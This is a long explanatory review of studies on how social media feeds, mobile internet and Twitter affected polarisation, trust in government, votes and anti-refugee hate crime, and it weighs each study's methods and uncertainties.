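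"Republican" priorities here are issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. After seven weeks, people who had newly switched to the algorithm gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along. This is consistent with the algorithm shifting opinions once, with no further change afterwards. The evidence is only suggestive, because people had chosen their original feeds themselves.

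Turning the algorithm on (−0.004 SD) or off (0.002 SD) did not affect a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation. People changed their minds about some issues without identifying more with a party or disliking the other one more. The opinion shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, but the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

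### Why switching off did not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts that people began to follow. X's algorithmic feed contained more posts by conservatives and political activists than the chronological one did, and far fewer from news organisations. It also showed people accounts they did not yet follow. Their account of what happened next goes like this:

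1. A user on the chronological feed switches to the algorithm and meets conservative activists there.
2. The user starts to follow some of them.
3. If the user later goes back to the chronological feed, these activists' posts are still in it.

The researchers had lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Turning the algorithm off did not significantly change whom people followed.

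They then used a smaller group who had run the browser extension to check what a return to the chronological feed would have looked like. The share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm than for people who had never switched to it. The two groups had shown no such difference before the experiment. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from about 3 to 16 points, but it is direct evidence that the algorithm can still affect what people see after they return to the chronological feed.

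New follows probably don't explain all of the change in opinions. Switching on the algorithm raised the proportion of people following any conservative account by 3.7 percentage points, but raised the proportion who called the Trump investigations unacceptable by 5.5 points and lowered positive views of Zelensky by 7.4 points. These estimates are uncertain and their ranges overlap, but some people may have changed their opinions without following anyone new. People may also have kept an opinion once formed, whatever their feed showed them later.

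The asymmetry may also arise because people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who accept the default. Those who chose it were somewhat older, more educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, but they could not match them on personality traits, such as how much people like to control what they see.

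If the explanation is right, the Meta experiment with chronological feeds could have found no effect even if the algorithm had earlier changed people's views. The people who received a chronological feed in 2020 had mostly used ranked feeds for years. Facebook's software had already helped determine which pages they followed and which groups they joined, and the chronological feed kept showing them those pages and groups. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), also considered measuring both switches the main advance on the Meta studies.

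Nobody has tested the effect of switching Facebook users to the ranked feed for the first time, and it would be hard to find many who had never used it. Facebook users in 2020 also saw less politics than users of X. Nyhan and colleagues looked for differences between newer and longer-standing members of Facebook and found none, but their experiment changed the sources people saw and left the ranking in place. The results from X are a good reason not to treat the 2020 findings as proof that Facebook's algorithm never influenced anyone's politics, but they are not evidence that it did.

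The direction of the shift may also be specific to X in 2023. The experiment ran less than a year after Elon Musk bought the company and about a year before he endorsed Trump. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist in Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the algorithm promotes whatever is most engaging, which happened to be more conservative in that place and year. The same kind of ranking might favour the left on another platform or in another country.

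### Moving hostile posts up and down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested a single change to people's feeds, whereas switching between two complete feeds changes thousands of things. *Science* published a revised version the next year. The researchers built a browser extension that intercepted the X feed as it loaded and sent it to a server, where a large language model scored each political post on eight features, such as partisan hostility, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working with the other party. If a post had at least four of the eight, the software could move it.

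The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who saw some politics on X. After three days with their normal feeds, 727 people joined a test that moved hostile posts down the feed, and 529 joined a test that added more of them. Each test had its own randomly chosen comparison group. The researchers could not see everything on X, so they took the extra hostile posts from other participants' feeds.

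| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Rating of the other party's supporters, 0–100 | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |
| 95% interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while scrolling, 0–100 | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

The two tests gave opposite results of similar size, which makes it less likely that either was a fluke. Nearly three-quarters of the participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so few can have guessed what answers the researchers hoped for. The changes in anger and sadness showed up in short surveys inside the feed but not in the survey afterwards. The change in ratings of the other side was still present the day after the experiment ended.

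Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be far smaller than 2 points. Piccardi and colleagues compare the change to about three years of rising hostility in the United States. The comparison is fair but sounds more dramatic than 2 points on a 100-point scale. They did not follow people for longer, so nobody knows whether the change lasted a month.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 volunteers on Facebook, X and Reddit either to the platforms' own ranking or to one of five new ones, for up to six months around the 2024 election. Three of the new rankings had won a competition among researchers. One ranking moved up posts that showed curiosity, compassion or reasoning. Another did the same and also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced some political posts with ones likely to interest both parties, and a fourth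 replaced some with posts that challenged stereotypes of the parties. The last added stories from 95 reliable news outlets with a range of political leanings.

Taken together, the new rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of their own side and the other side narrowed by 1.5 points, partly because they liked their own side less. Individually, only the ranking that also moved down insults and outrage (−0.042 SD) and the one that added news (−0.044 SD) had significant effects. But all five estimates were reductions, and the study was too small to show that any one ranking worked better than the others.

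The news result fits an earlier experiment. In 2021, the economist Ro'ee Levy reported that asking Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets with opposing political views had reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues were surprised to find that their own participants had not become better informed about the news, so learning more facts does not seem to explain the change.

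The researchers found no significant effects on support for partisan violence or empathy with the other side. The polarisation result only just passed the 5% threshold, and it was one of ten main outcomes. Responses fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 3,739 in the last, but the researchers found no sign that dropout had made the groups differ from one another. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their ordinary feeds on their phones, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

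Platforms could lose users by adopting such rankings, though this experiment found mixed effects on time spent. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly in the groups that saw added news or posts that challenged stereotypes.

### Why the results differ

The estimates disagree less than the headlines about them.

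| Experiment | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues, 2020 | A third fewer posts from like-minded sources | No more than 0.03 SD either way, not significant |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | No Facebook for five weeks | −0.031 SD, not significant after adjustment |
| Gauthier and colleagues, 2023 | X's algorithm switched on | −0.004 SD, not significant (measure includes partisanship) |
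| Stray and colleagues, 2024–25 | Five new rankings combined | −0.027 SD, significant |
| Piccardi and colleagues, 2024 | 91% fewer hostile posts | Other side rated 2.1 points higher, significant |

Leaving Facebook and using a friendlier ranking had almost identical estimated effects on polarisation. The main difference is that the first team used a stricter test, but newspapers could report the first result as "Facebook does not polarise" and the second as "better algorithms reduce polarisation". Both results are compatible with a real effect of about 0.03 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 51st.

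The larger effect in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues may partly reflect chance. A small experiment can reach significance only if its estimate is fairly large, so those that do tend to overstate the true effect. But their treatment was also much more concentrated on hostile posts. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day on X, about 17 of them hostile by the researchers' definition, and the experiment removed 91% of those, or about 15 a day. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded sources on Facebook, participants saw 51 fewer like-minded posts a day, but most of these had nothing to do with politics, and participants saw little more than one fewer uncivil post a day.

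The amount of hostile material can't be the whole explanation, because showing people only about four more hostile posts a day had as large an estimated effect as removing 15. The intervals are wide, though, so the true effects could still be quite different. It is also possible that adding a few hostile posts does more harm than removing many does good. Nyhan and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their own results. For ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and an increase might have had a larger effect.

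Two findings from X in 2023 are harder to reconcile. In the audit by Milli and colleagues early that year, readers felt worse about the other side immediately after seeing the ranked feed's political tweets. A few months later, seven weeks on the ranked feed did not change how much people disliked the other side. Such immediate reactions may fade. The chronological feed also contained plenty of hostile posts, so switching feeds changed their number much less than removing nine in ten of them did.

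The results also depend on what the researchers asked about. Many people have held their feelings about the two parties for years, while in 2023 opinions on a new criminal investigation or a distant war were still forming. Gauthier and colleagues would have found no political effect if they had measured only partisanship and affective polarisation. The Meta team did ask about particular issues, so the choice of questions alone can't explain its null results.

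The rankings that reduced dislike of the other side moved hostile posts down or added more constructive or more reliable material. None worked by removing false stories, and a hostile post can be accurate. The experiment that removed most content from untrustworthy sources had no measurable effect. This is evidence that such sources did not greatly affect the average Facebook user in 2020. It is weaker evidence about the small group who saw most of the misinformation, because even a substantial change in their views would barely change the average across all participants.

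## Comparing places and years: polarisation and votes

The experiments on feeds lasted six months at most and changed what relatively few people saw, so they would largely miss effects that build up over years or that work by changing how politicians and television channels behave. Economists and political scientists have looked for these effects by comparing age groups, regions and countries to see whether politics changed more where more people were online.

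These comparisons measure access to the internet, or to one platform, as a whole. People who join Twitter may see bots and false stories, but also accurate news, jokes and politicians' own posts, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of disinformation or of a ranking algorithm.

### Polarisation by age

If the internet were the main cause of growing polarisation in the United States, polarisation should have grown most among the heaviest internet users. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) tested this in *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?*, using the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey series. Their index combined measures that other researchers had proposed, including the gap between people's ratings of the two parties and how often people vote for the same party for president and the House of Representatives.

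In the final version of the study, the index rose twice as much between 1996 and 2016 among people aged 65 and over as among those aged 18 to 39, according to the economists' summary for the Cato Institute (2017). Brown University's *Web use does not account for the rapid growth in political polarization* (2017) reports that affective polarisation grew three times as fast in the older group. Yet fewer than 40% of the older group got information about the 2016 campaign online, compared with over 75% of the younger one. The economists found a similar pattern when they predicted internet access from education, race and other characteristics as well as age.

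This pattern is hard to explain by social media use alone. Older people used social media at about a third of the rate of young adults, but their polarisation index rose twice as much. If social media had caused the whole rise and affected only its users, its effect on each older user would have to be roughly six times as strong as on each younger one.

Social media can also affect people who don't use it. They may hear a rumour from a relative, or watch a television presenter discuss a quarrel that began on Twitter. Boxell and his co-authors accept that social media could influence them through personal contact, or by pushing news outlets and politicians towards more extreme positions. They argue that these indirect effects, or the differences in how age groups respond, would have to be very large for the internet to be the main cause of rising polarisation. That seems right if the influence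 passes mainly between individuals. But if social media made politicians more extreme, voters of every age would see the same politicians, and comparing age groups would not reveal the effect.

Social media may have polarised the young while something else, such as cable news, polarised the old. The study is therefore good evidence that the internet was not the only important cause, but weaker evidence that its effect was small.

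In *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome*, the same economists found that Trump did best relative to earlier Republican candidates among the groups least active online. This makes it harder to attribute his victory to the internet, but he might have done even worse among internet users without its influence.

Studies that follow the spread of internet connections have found more polarisation. Boxell and colleagues cite work by Lelkes and others that used differences in state laws affecting broadband rollout and concluded that new media had worsened existing tensions. The economist Nikita Melnikov studied the arrival of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary web browsing and video, using surveys of almost 1.8 million Americans between 2008 and 2017. According to his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Mobile internet and political polarization*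 (2021), Democrats became more liberal and Republicans more conservative after 3G reached their area. In a later abstract, published by the Toulouse School of Economics (2024), he attributed part of the change to Republicans consuming fake news and misinformation, and part to Democrats consuming traditional news.

Melnikov's results concern political views and support for parties, while the largest age gap in the other study was in dislike of the other side, so both could be right. His study is also one of the few of this kind to connect polarisation with false news, but other things that mobile internet brought people may also have contributed.

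### Polarisation across countries

The internet spread through every rich country, so if it were the main cause of affective polarisation, we would expect dislike of other parties to have grown in most of them. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, combined 149 surveys from twelve countries, going back about four decades. It measured how much higher people rated their own party than other parties on a scale from 0 to 100. In the United States, the average gap grew from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020.

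| Country | Change per decade, whole period (points) | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | +2.8 | +9.3 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.4 |
| France | +2.6 | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | +1.7 | +3.4 |
| Canada | +1.5 | −0.1 | +4.7 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | −2.3 | +6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | −4.7 | +0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
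| Norway | −1.5 | −3.0 | +0.4 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.3 | +3.4 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 |

Over the whole period, polarisation fell in half of the countries. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, a 2020 draft covering nine countries, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro concluded that the internet was a less likely explanation than changes more specific to the United States, such as partisan cable news and growing racial divisions. According to NBER's summary of the draft, *Affective Polarization in the Wealthy, Democratic World*, internet use had grown faster in the countries where polarisation fell.

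The figures for the two periods weaken that argument. In every country except Switzerland, the trend was higher after 2000 than before. This is consistent with the internet having contributed, but other changes across rich countries at about the same time could have produced the same pattern. The later trends are also very uncertain. All except Germany's rest on three to seven surveys, and only the American and German trends differ significantly from zero.

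The published version is more cautious than the draft. It still finds no positive link between growth in internet use and growth in polarisation, but Boxell and colleagues warn that twelve countries are too few for firm conclusions about causes. They found that growth in polarisation was most strongly linked to polarisation among politicians, but either could have caused the other.

### Mobile internet and trust in government

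The spread of 3G networks allowed a much larger comparison. For *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) used surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. They compared how opinion changed in regions that gained coverage with how it changed over the same years in regions that did not, so lasting differences between regions could not produce the result.

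In the average region, 39% of the population gained 3G coverage over the decade. The estimates imply that this lowered the share of people confident in their national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. If only people who gained coverage changed their minds, about one in 16 of them lost confidence.

Guriev and colleagues found that government approval did not start falling before 3G coverage arrived, which suggests that coverage did not simply spread fastest to places already turning against their governments. They also used the frequency of lightning, which damages equipment and makes networks more expensive to build, to predict where 3G would spread more slowly, and this confirmed that 3G reduced approval. Older 2G networks, too slow for much beyond calls and texts, had no such effect. 3G also did not reduce confidence in the local police, whose work people can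 judge without the internet.

The loss of confidence occurred only where governments did not censor the internet, and it was greater where they controlled the traditional media. In the least corrupt countries, 3G increased approval of the government. Real corruption scandals also raised perceived corruption more in regions with 3G. Much of the lost trust may therefore have come from people learning true things about their governments.

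The researchers lacked the data to test how much false news contributed. Their examples include both Klaus Iohannis, who won Romania's presidency in 2014 as an anti-corruption candidate and became known as the "Facebook President", and Jair Bolsonaro, whose 2018 campaign in Brazil spread false stories on a large scale through WhatsApp.

Guriev and colleagues examined 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies to see whether governments lost votes because people had lost confidence in them. In the average region, the share of the population with 3G coverage rose from 37% to 90% over the decade.

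| Outcome | Estimated effect of a decade of 3G expansion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Governing party's vote | −4.7 |
| Right-wing populist vote | +4.6 |
| Left-wing populist vote | +3.6 |
| Turnout | −2 |

Opposition parties that were not populist did not gain votes, so the vote against governments was more than a general demand for change. But the expansion of mobile internet also reduced votes for populist parties when they were in government. *Mobile Internet and the Rise of Communitarian Politics* reports that, across 82,094 European municipalities, mobile internet increased support for parties that campaigned on nationalism and hostility to minorities. Neither study shows whether voters responded to false stories, to accurate reporting, or to populists' greater skill at using social media.

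### Twitter and the vote for Donald Trump

*The Effect of Social Media on Elections* (Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) found that Twitter reduced the vote for Donald Trump. His digital director in 2016, Brad Parscale, had said that "Facebook and Twitter were the reason we won this thing".

The researchers could not just compare places with many and few Twitter users, because Twitter was most popular among young, educated people in cities, who tend to vote Democratic anyway. They instead used South by Southwest, a technology, film and music festival held every March in Austin, Texas, because it had given some counties more Twitter users for reasons unrelated to politics.

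Few people had heard of Twitter before the 2007 festival. The company put screens in the conference hallways and let people sign up by text message, and Twitter's monthly growth rate quadrupled. People who joined during the festival then used Twitter at home. A social network becomes more useful as more of one's neighbours join, so Twitter use grew faster in counties with a few more early users and was still higher there years later.

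Counties whose residents are interested in a technology festival may be unusual in other ways. Fujiwara and colleagues therefore compared when followers of the festival's Twitter account had joined Twitter. In 108 counties, the earliest of these followers had joined in March 2007. Another 20 counties had followers who joined in 2006 but none who joined in March 2007, and 47 had both. Both groups of followers were presumably interested in the festival, but only the number who joined in March 2007 predicted how many Twitter users a county would have later.

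The estimate for 2016 comes from data on about 3,000 counties, adjusted for characteristics such as population, education and past votes:

1. A county with 10% more followers who joined in March 2007 had about 5.2% more Twitter users by 2014–15.
2. The same 10% increase in followers went with a vote share for Trump about 0.11 percentage points lower.
3. If the followers affected the vote only by bringing more people to Twitter, then 5.2% more users cost Trump 0.11 points, and 10% more users cost him 0.11 × 10 ÷ 5.2, or about 0.21 points.

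Economists call this an instrumental-variable design. The result for 2020 was almost identical.

The researchers calculate that 30% more Twitter users would have lowered Trump's vote share by 0.63 percentage points. If those votes had gone to Clinton, the margin would have shifted by 1.26 points in her favour, enough to reverse Trump's narrow wins in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin and possibly win her the election.

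Survey data suggest that independents and moderates changed their votes most. One likely reason is what they saw on Twitter, where 60% of American users identified as Democrats in 2018 and tweets about Trump leaned heavily against him. Another is that Trump's own tweets put moderates off. The study's design cannot separate these explanations, though Twitter also lowered Trump's vote in the 2016 Republican primaries and had little effect on Republicans running for Congress.

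This result depends on the assumption that the number of festival followers who joined in March 2007 had no connection with the 2016 vote except through Twitter. Good evidence supports this assumption. The number did not predict the results of elections before Twitter existed, as far back as 1924, and sign-ups during other festivals in 2007 did not predict later Twitter use or changes in the Republican vote. The two groups of followers also had nearly identical political leanings.

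But Trump was an unusual candidate. If places with many technology workers disliked him more than they had disliked earlier Republicans, past elections would not show it, and his results could differ from those of Republicans running for Congress even if Twitter had no effect. Fujiwara and colleagues adjusted for education and employment in IT. With the fewest adjustments, the link between followers and Trump's vote was almost five times as strong. They calculate that for the true effect to be zero, unmeasured differences between counties would have to matter 1.7 to 7 times as much as all the measured ones they added, depending on the method. Twitter therefore probably had some effect, but its size is less certain.

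An unpublished study by Rotesi reached the opposite conclusion, that Twitter had reduced the Democratic vote. It relied on differences in local Twitter use that arose when professional basketball players with Twitter accounts changed teams. Fujiwara and colleagues object that the study combined the presidential elections from 2008 to 2016 into one estimate, so readers cannot check whether the places it compared were already voting differently before Twitter arrived.

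The festival study estimates the effect of one county having more Twitter users while the rest of the country stays the same. If Trump's tweets won him votes by filling television news everywhere, the estimate would not include those votes. Russian accounts or bots could also have won him some votes while the rest of Twitter lost him more, so the study doesn't show that they failed to help him. Its data come from before Elon Musk bought Twitter, so its findings are compatible with the 2023 experiment in which X's algorithm moved some users' opinions to the right. Müller and Schwarz had earlier used the same festival to study hate crime.

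### A review of 496 studies

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covers 496 articles on digital media and politics, found in a search that ended in September 2021. It classifies 354 results on the ten most studied political outcomes as good or bad for democracy.

| Outcome | Direction of most results |
|---|---|
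| Political participation | Beneficial |
| Political knowledge, variety of news seen | Mostly beneficial, less consistent |
| Willingness to express political views | Mixed |
| Contact mainly with like-minded people | Harmful, less consistent |
| Trust in institutions | Harmful |
| Polarisation, populism, hate, exposure to misinformation | Harmful |

Most of these results are correlations, so they may reflect the kind of people who use digital media. Only 24 articles had designs that could support causal claims. Their results were broadly similar, with more participation and knowledge but also more polarisation and less trust.

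Most of the beneficial results came from emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, while the harmful ones came mainly from Europe and the United States. One possible reason is that the internet adds more where independent news is scarce, as the 3G study found. But researchers had done very little work in some parts of the world, including much of Africa, and the difference may partly reflect which outcomes they chose to study in each place.

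The review counts the direction of results but not their size, so a 0.03 SD rise in polarisation counts as much as a rise ten times as large. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found few null results for some outcomes, possibly because researchers had left them unpublished. Researchers had registered their plans in advance for only 13 of the 354 results. The search for studies ended before the Meta team published its experiments from the 2020 election, most of which found no significant effect on polarisation.

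The labels "beneficial" and "harmful" also need care, because the review usually counts a loss of trust in government as harmful, even if an accurate report of corruption caused it. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues acknowledge this problem for authoritarian countries, and left readers to judge the causal results from those countries for themselves. The problem also arises in democracies, where voters can have good reasons to stop trusting a government.

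## Natural experiments on hate crime

Police forces and charities record where and when people attack refugees or minorities. Economists can use those records to check whether attacks rise most in places where many people use social media, and whether they stop rising during outages. Amnesty had no comparison of this kind for Myanmar. The best-known study to make one, *Fanning the Flames of Hate* by Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021), covers Germany after more than a million refugees arrived in 2015 and 2016.

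The study became famous in August 2018, when the *New York Times* reported an early version, three years before a journal published it. The estimates below come from Müller and Schwarz's draft of May 2019. In the abstract of the published article, they still use Facebook and internet outages to argue that the link between social media and hate crime is causal, but they no longer say, as they did in the draft, that outages "fully undo" it.

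### Attacks on refugees in Germany

Two German organisations, the Amadeu Antonio Foundation and Pro Asyl, listed 3,335 anti-refugee incidents between January 2015 and early 2017. Two-thirds were damage to property, mostly refugees' homes. The rest included 534 assaults, 339 incidents at demonstrations and 225 cases of arson. Müller and Schwarz sorted the incidents by place and date, across 4,466 municipalities and 111 weeks.

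Facebook did not publish figures for how many people used it in each town, so the economists turned to the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party opposed to immigration. The page had more followers than any other German party's. Anyone could post on it, and the AfD did not threaten to delete racist comments. It gave the economists two measures:

- **Local use.** They found the home towns of 39,632 people who had posted, commented or liked something on the page, and divided the number in each municipality by its population. The average was about three per 10,000 residents.
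- **Weekly hostility.** They counted the posts on the page each week that contained the German word for refugee. The count ranged from 2 to 259.

Neither measure is much use alone. Towns with many AfD page users may have more attacks because more extremists live there, and weeks with many posts may have more attacks because something in the news angered people. Müller and Schwarz therefore multiplied the two measures. Invented figures for two groups of towns show why this helps.

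| Attacks per week | Quiet week | Week with many refugee posts | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns with many AfD page users | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Towns with few | 6 | 9 | 3 |

The first group has more attacks even in a quiet week, and both groups have more in a busy one. A permanent difference between the towns and a nationwide rise in tension could explain all of that, but not why attacks rise by five more in the first group. The product of the two measures captures this extra rise, because it is largest where many users and many posts coincide. In simplified form, the regression is:

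attacks per asylum seeker = *β* × (local users per resident × refugee posts that week) + the municipality's usual level + the week's national level + adjustments

A positive *β* means that attacks rise more steeply with the number of posts in places with more AfD page users. Bochum and Hannover, for example, differ by about one standard deviation in users per resident. If one week had relatively few refugee posts and another had 123 more, attacks would rise more between those weeks in the city with more users, by about 35% of the average rate of attacks.

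Müller and Schwarz attributed one-tenth of all anti-refugee violence, or about 330 of the recorded incidents, to Facebook's effect. Many readers thought Facebook had caused a third or a half of the violence because they misread figures that compare places as shares of the total. The *Times* gave an increase of 50%, which a revision of the study had already cut to 35%, according to Newton in *Facebook should help us understand the link between political speech and violence*.

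A town with many AfD page users may also have a committed far-right scene, which might react more violently to bad news about refugees even without Facebook. The economists allowed for this by letting the effect of busy weeks vary with 29 other local characteristics, including votes for the neo-Nazi NPD, past murders by neo-Nazis and the number of Jews deported under Hitler. Including them all reduced the estimate by about a quarter. The AfD's vote share did not predict a steeper rise in attacks once the regression included the party's Facebook users. But people who comment on the AfD's page are probably more committed than those who only vote for it, and election results don't measure that difference.

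### Switching Facebook off

Facebook outages offer a way around this problem, because extremists still live in the same towns and can still read the same news elsewhere. If Facebook causes the extra rise in attacks, the first group of towns in the example should have about 13 attacks in a busy week with an outage, a rise of 3 as in the other towns. If far-right towns simply react more strongly to the news, the first group should still have 18. An outage also helps to show whether posts lead to attacks or attacks lead to posts. If attacks made people post but posts had no effect on attacks, an outage would reduce posting without changing the number of attacks.

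Müller and Schwarz used two kinds of outage. They identified eight major nationwide Facebook outages from press reports. They also identified 313 severe local internet disruptions, each covering one municipality in one week, from a website that collects complaints about internet providers.

| | Facebook outages | Local internet outages |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 8, nationwide | 313 municipality-weeks |
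| Attacks during outages, compared with the average rate | About 40% lower | About 70% lower |
| Extra rise in places with more AfD page users | Roughly cancelled | More than cancelled |
| Random fake outages that gave a weaker result | 95% | 97% |

The last row shows a test of whether chance could explain the result. The economists replaced the real outages with randomly chosen ones 500 times and reran the analysis. Only 3–5% of these random sets gave a result as strong as the real one.

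That is reassuring, but attacks were so rare that the internet outages provide very little evidence. The data cover 495,726 municipality-weeks, with about one attack for every 149 of them. At that rate, the 313 municipality-weeks with outages would contain about two attacks, and a 70% fall would mean one or two fewer. Even if outages had no effect, there would be about a one-in-eight chance of seeing no attacks in that many municipality-weeks. The regression is more complex than a simple count, since it divides attacks by the number of asylum seekers and compares each place with its own usual level, but it still relies on the same few attacks. Müller and Schwarz got similar results with a broader measure that covered over 1,200 municipality-weeks, though even those would contain only about eight attacks.

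The size of the estimate is suspicious too. If an outage cancels Facebook's contribution, heavy-use towns should fall to the level of the others. In the data on internet outages, the outage's estimated effect is more than five times as large as the Facebook effect it is supposed to cancel. Müller and Schwarz reply that an outage cuts people off completely, while even towns with few AfD page users normally have some Facebook use. That could explain a somewhat larger effect, but five times seems too much. A simpler explanation is that the estimate is very imprecise.

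Facebook outages have the opposite weakness, as there were only eight. Each one affected the whole country, and an average week had about 30 attacks, so there was plenty of violence to measure, but those weeks could have been unusual for other reasons. That makes the 40% fall, which comes from comparing weeks, hard to believe. Another reason for doubt is that Facebook normally repairs such failures within a day, while the data treat the whole week as affected. The comparison between towns within the same week is more convincing, although it was significant at the usual 5% level only with the full set of adjustments, not in the basic analysis.

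Other explanations for the drop look less likely. Local posts and comments on the AfD page fell during internet outages, so many people evidently did not switch to their phones when the internet failed at home. The drop is also less likely to reflect victims or witnesses having trouble reporting attacks, because the records were compiled long afterwards and the result held for the half of incidents that came from the police or parliament. Finally, the effect of an outage was no greater in places with more broadband, as it should have been if would-be attackers had been busy fixing their connections.

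### Cologne, Nutella and the critics of 2018

The economist Tyler Cowen soon criticised the *Times* article in Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018). Drawing on the technology analyst Ben Thompson, he pointed out that posts and attacks both spiked after New Year's Eve 2015, when groups of men sexually assaulted women in Cologne. News of the assaults could have caused both spikes. The regression removes any nationwide rise caused by Cologne, so this objection works only if places with many AfD page users reacted more strongly for reasons unrelated to Facebook. That is possible, so the case that Facebook contributed to the attacks depends heavily on the evidence from the outages.

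Cowen also mocked the use of Nutella's Facebook page in the study. Müller and Schwarz wanted a measure of Facebook use with no connection to politics, so they chose people who had interacted with the German page for the chocolate spread. The page's 32 million likes were the worldwide total, and the economists could locate only 21,915 German users, or about five per municipality. Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* reported that the researcher Jonas Kaiser doubted there was a separate German page.

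The main estimates in the 2019 draft, at least, do not rest on Nutella, as Cowen thought, but on the AfD's Facebook page. The Nutella measure is a check that gives similar answers. A crude count of Facebook users would also tend to hide a real link between Facebook use and anti-refugee violence, because random errors blur the differences between towns. Errors would create a false link only if they were related to the violence, and nobody has shown why Nutella fans who reveal their home towns would be more common in places where refugees are attacked.

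Thompson was bothered that all of the study's extra checks had confirmed the result, because a thorough search usually finds where a result breaks down. One of these checks is weaker than it looks. Müller and Schwarz write that violent crimes drove the link entirely, because they found nothing significant for incidents at demonstrations. But such incidents were rare, and the estimate for them was too imprecise to show whether there was a link. Relative to how often the incidents happened, it was about as large as the estimate for property damage.

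Posts on the AfD page about the European Union, Islam or Jews did not predict attacks on refugees, so general activity on the page does not explain the link between posts about refugees and attacks. That link was also weaker in weeks when the Brexit vote, Donald Trump's election or the European football championship dominated the news. This fits the idea that attention to refugees matters, but those events filled television and newspapers as well as Facebook.

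Schwarz thought the outages were the best answer to his critics. To disprove causation, he said in an article reposted by Low (2018), "you would need an alternative explanation" for why the link disappears when Facebook is down. Cowen and Thompson had offered one, though it still gives Facebook a causal role. They suggested that attackers were using Facebook to organise, as they might once have used the telephone. This would better explain a sudden drop, since hatred built up over months of reading a one-sided feed should not vanish within days of an outage.

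Müller and Schwarz believe that Facebook posts push some people who are already hostile into acting. They write that they do not think "social media itself causes crimes against refugees out of thin air", and that local xenophobia has many older causes. An outage can't separate the effect of posts from the telephone explanation, because it stops people both from reading posts and from contacting one another.

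### Germany's law against online hate

The same economists used a change in German law as a different test. The Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) became law in October 2017, and its penalties took effect in January 2018. It required social networks with more than two million users in Germany to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and decide on harder cases within seven days. A company that systematically failed to comply risked a fine of up to €50 million.

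After January 2018, users could still reach Facebook and contact each other there, but they should have seen less hate speech. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) used a longer list of 10,080 anti-refugee incidents to test whether attacks fell more in municipalities where more people followed the AfD on Facebook. For each additional standard deviation of followers per resident, incidents fell by a further 1%, or to about 990 where there would otherwise have been 1,000.

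Attacks had been falling since the height of the refugee crisis, but before the law they had followed similar trends in places with many and few AfD followers. This makes it less likely that attacks later fell more in places with many followers just because those places had more attacks to begin with. The result also held when the economists adjusted for the AfD's vote in the September 2017 election, just before the law came in, and for the number of refugees already living in each place.

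They then compared Germany with an average of 21 other countries, weighted to closely match Germany's hate crime record in earlier years. After the law, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than this average. That figure includes crimes against every group, not only refugees, while the 1% estimate leaves out any fall that occurred equally everywhere. Because of these differences, neither estimate can be used to check the size of the other, but both suggest a reduction.

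The economists conclude that the law prevented attacks partly by making them harder to coordinate. They used descriptions of the incidents to count the participants, and the law's estimated effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one. They also used a long-running German survey that questions the same people repeatedly, and found no sign that social media users had become friendlier to refugees than non-users had, even among AfD supporters.

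This fits the sudden drop during outages, but the law is poorly suited to disrupting a plot. Andres and Slivko (2021) point out in *Combating Online Hate Speech* that platforms had to act only on complaints, and that people who share hateful posts with like-minded friends are unlikely to report one another. If coordination is the explanation, it may be more about extremists finding each other in public than about planning a particular arson.

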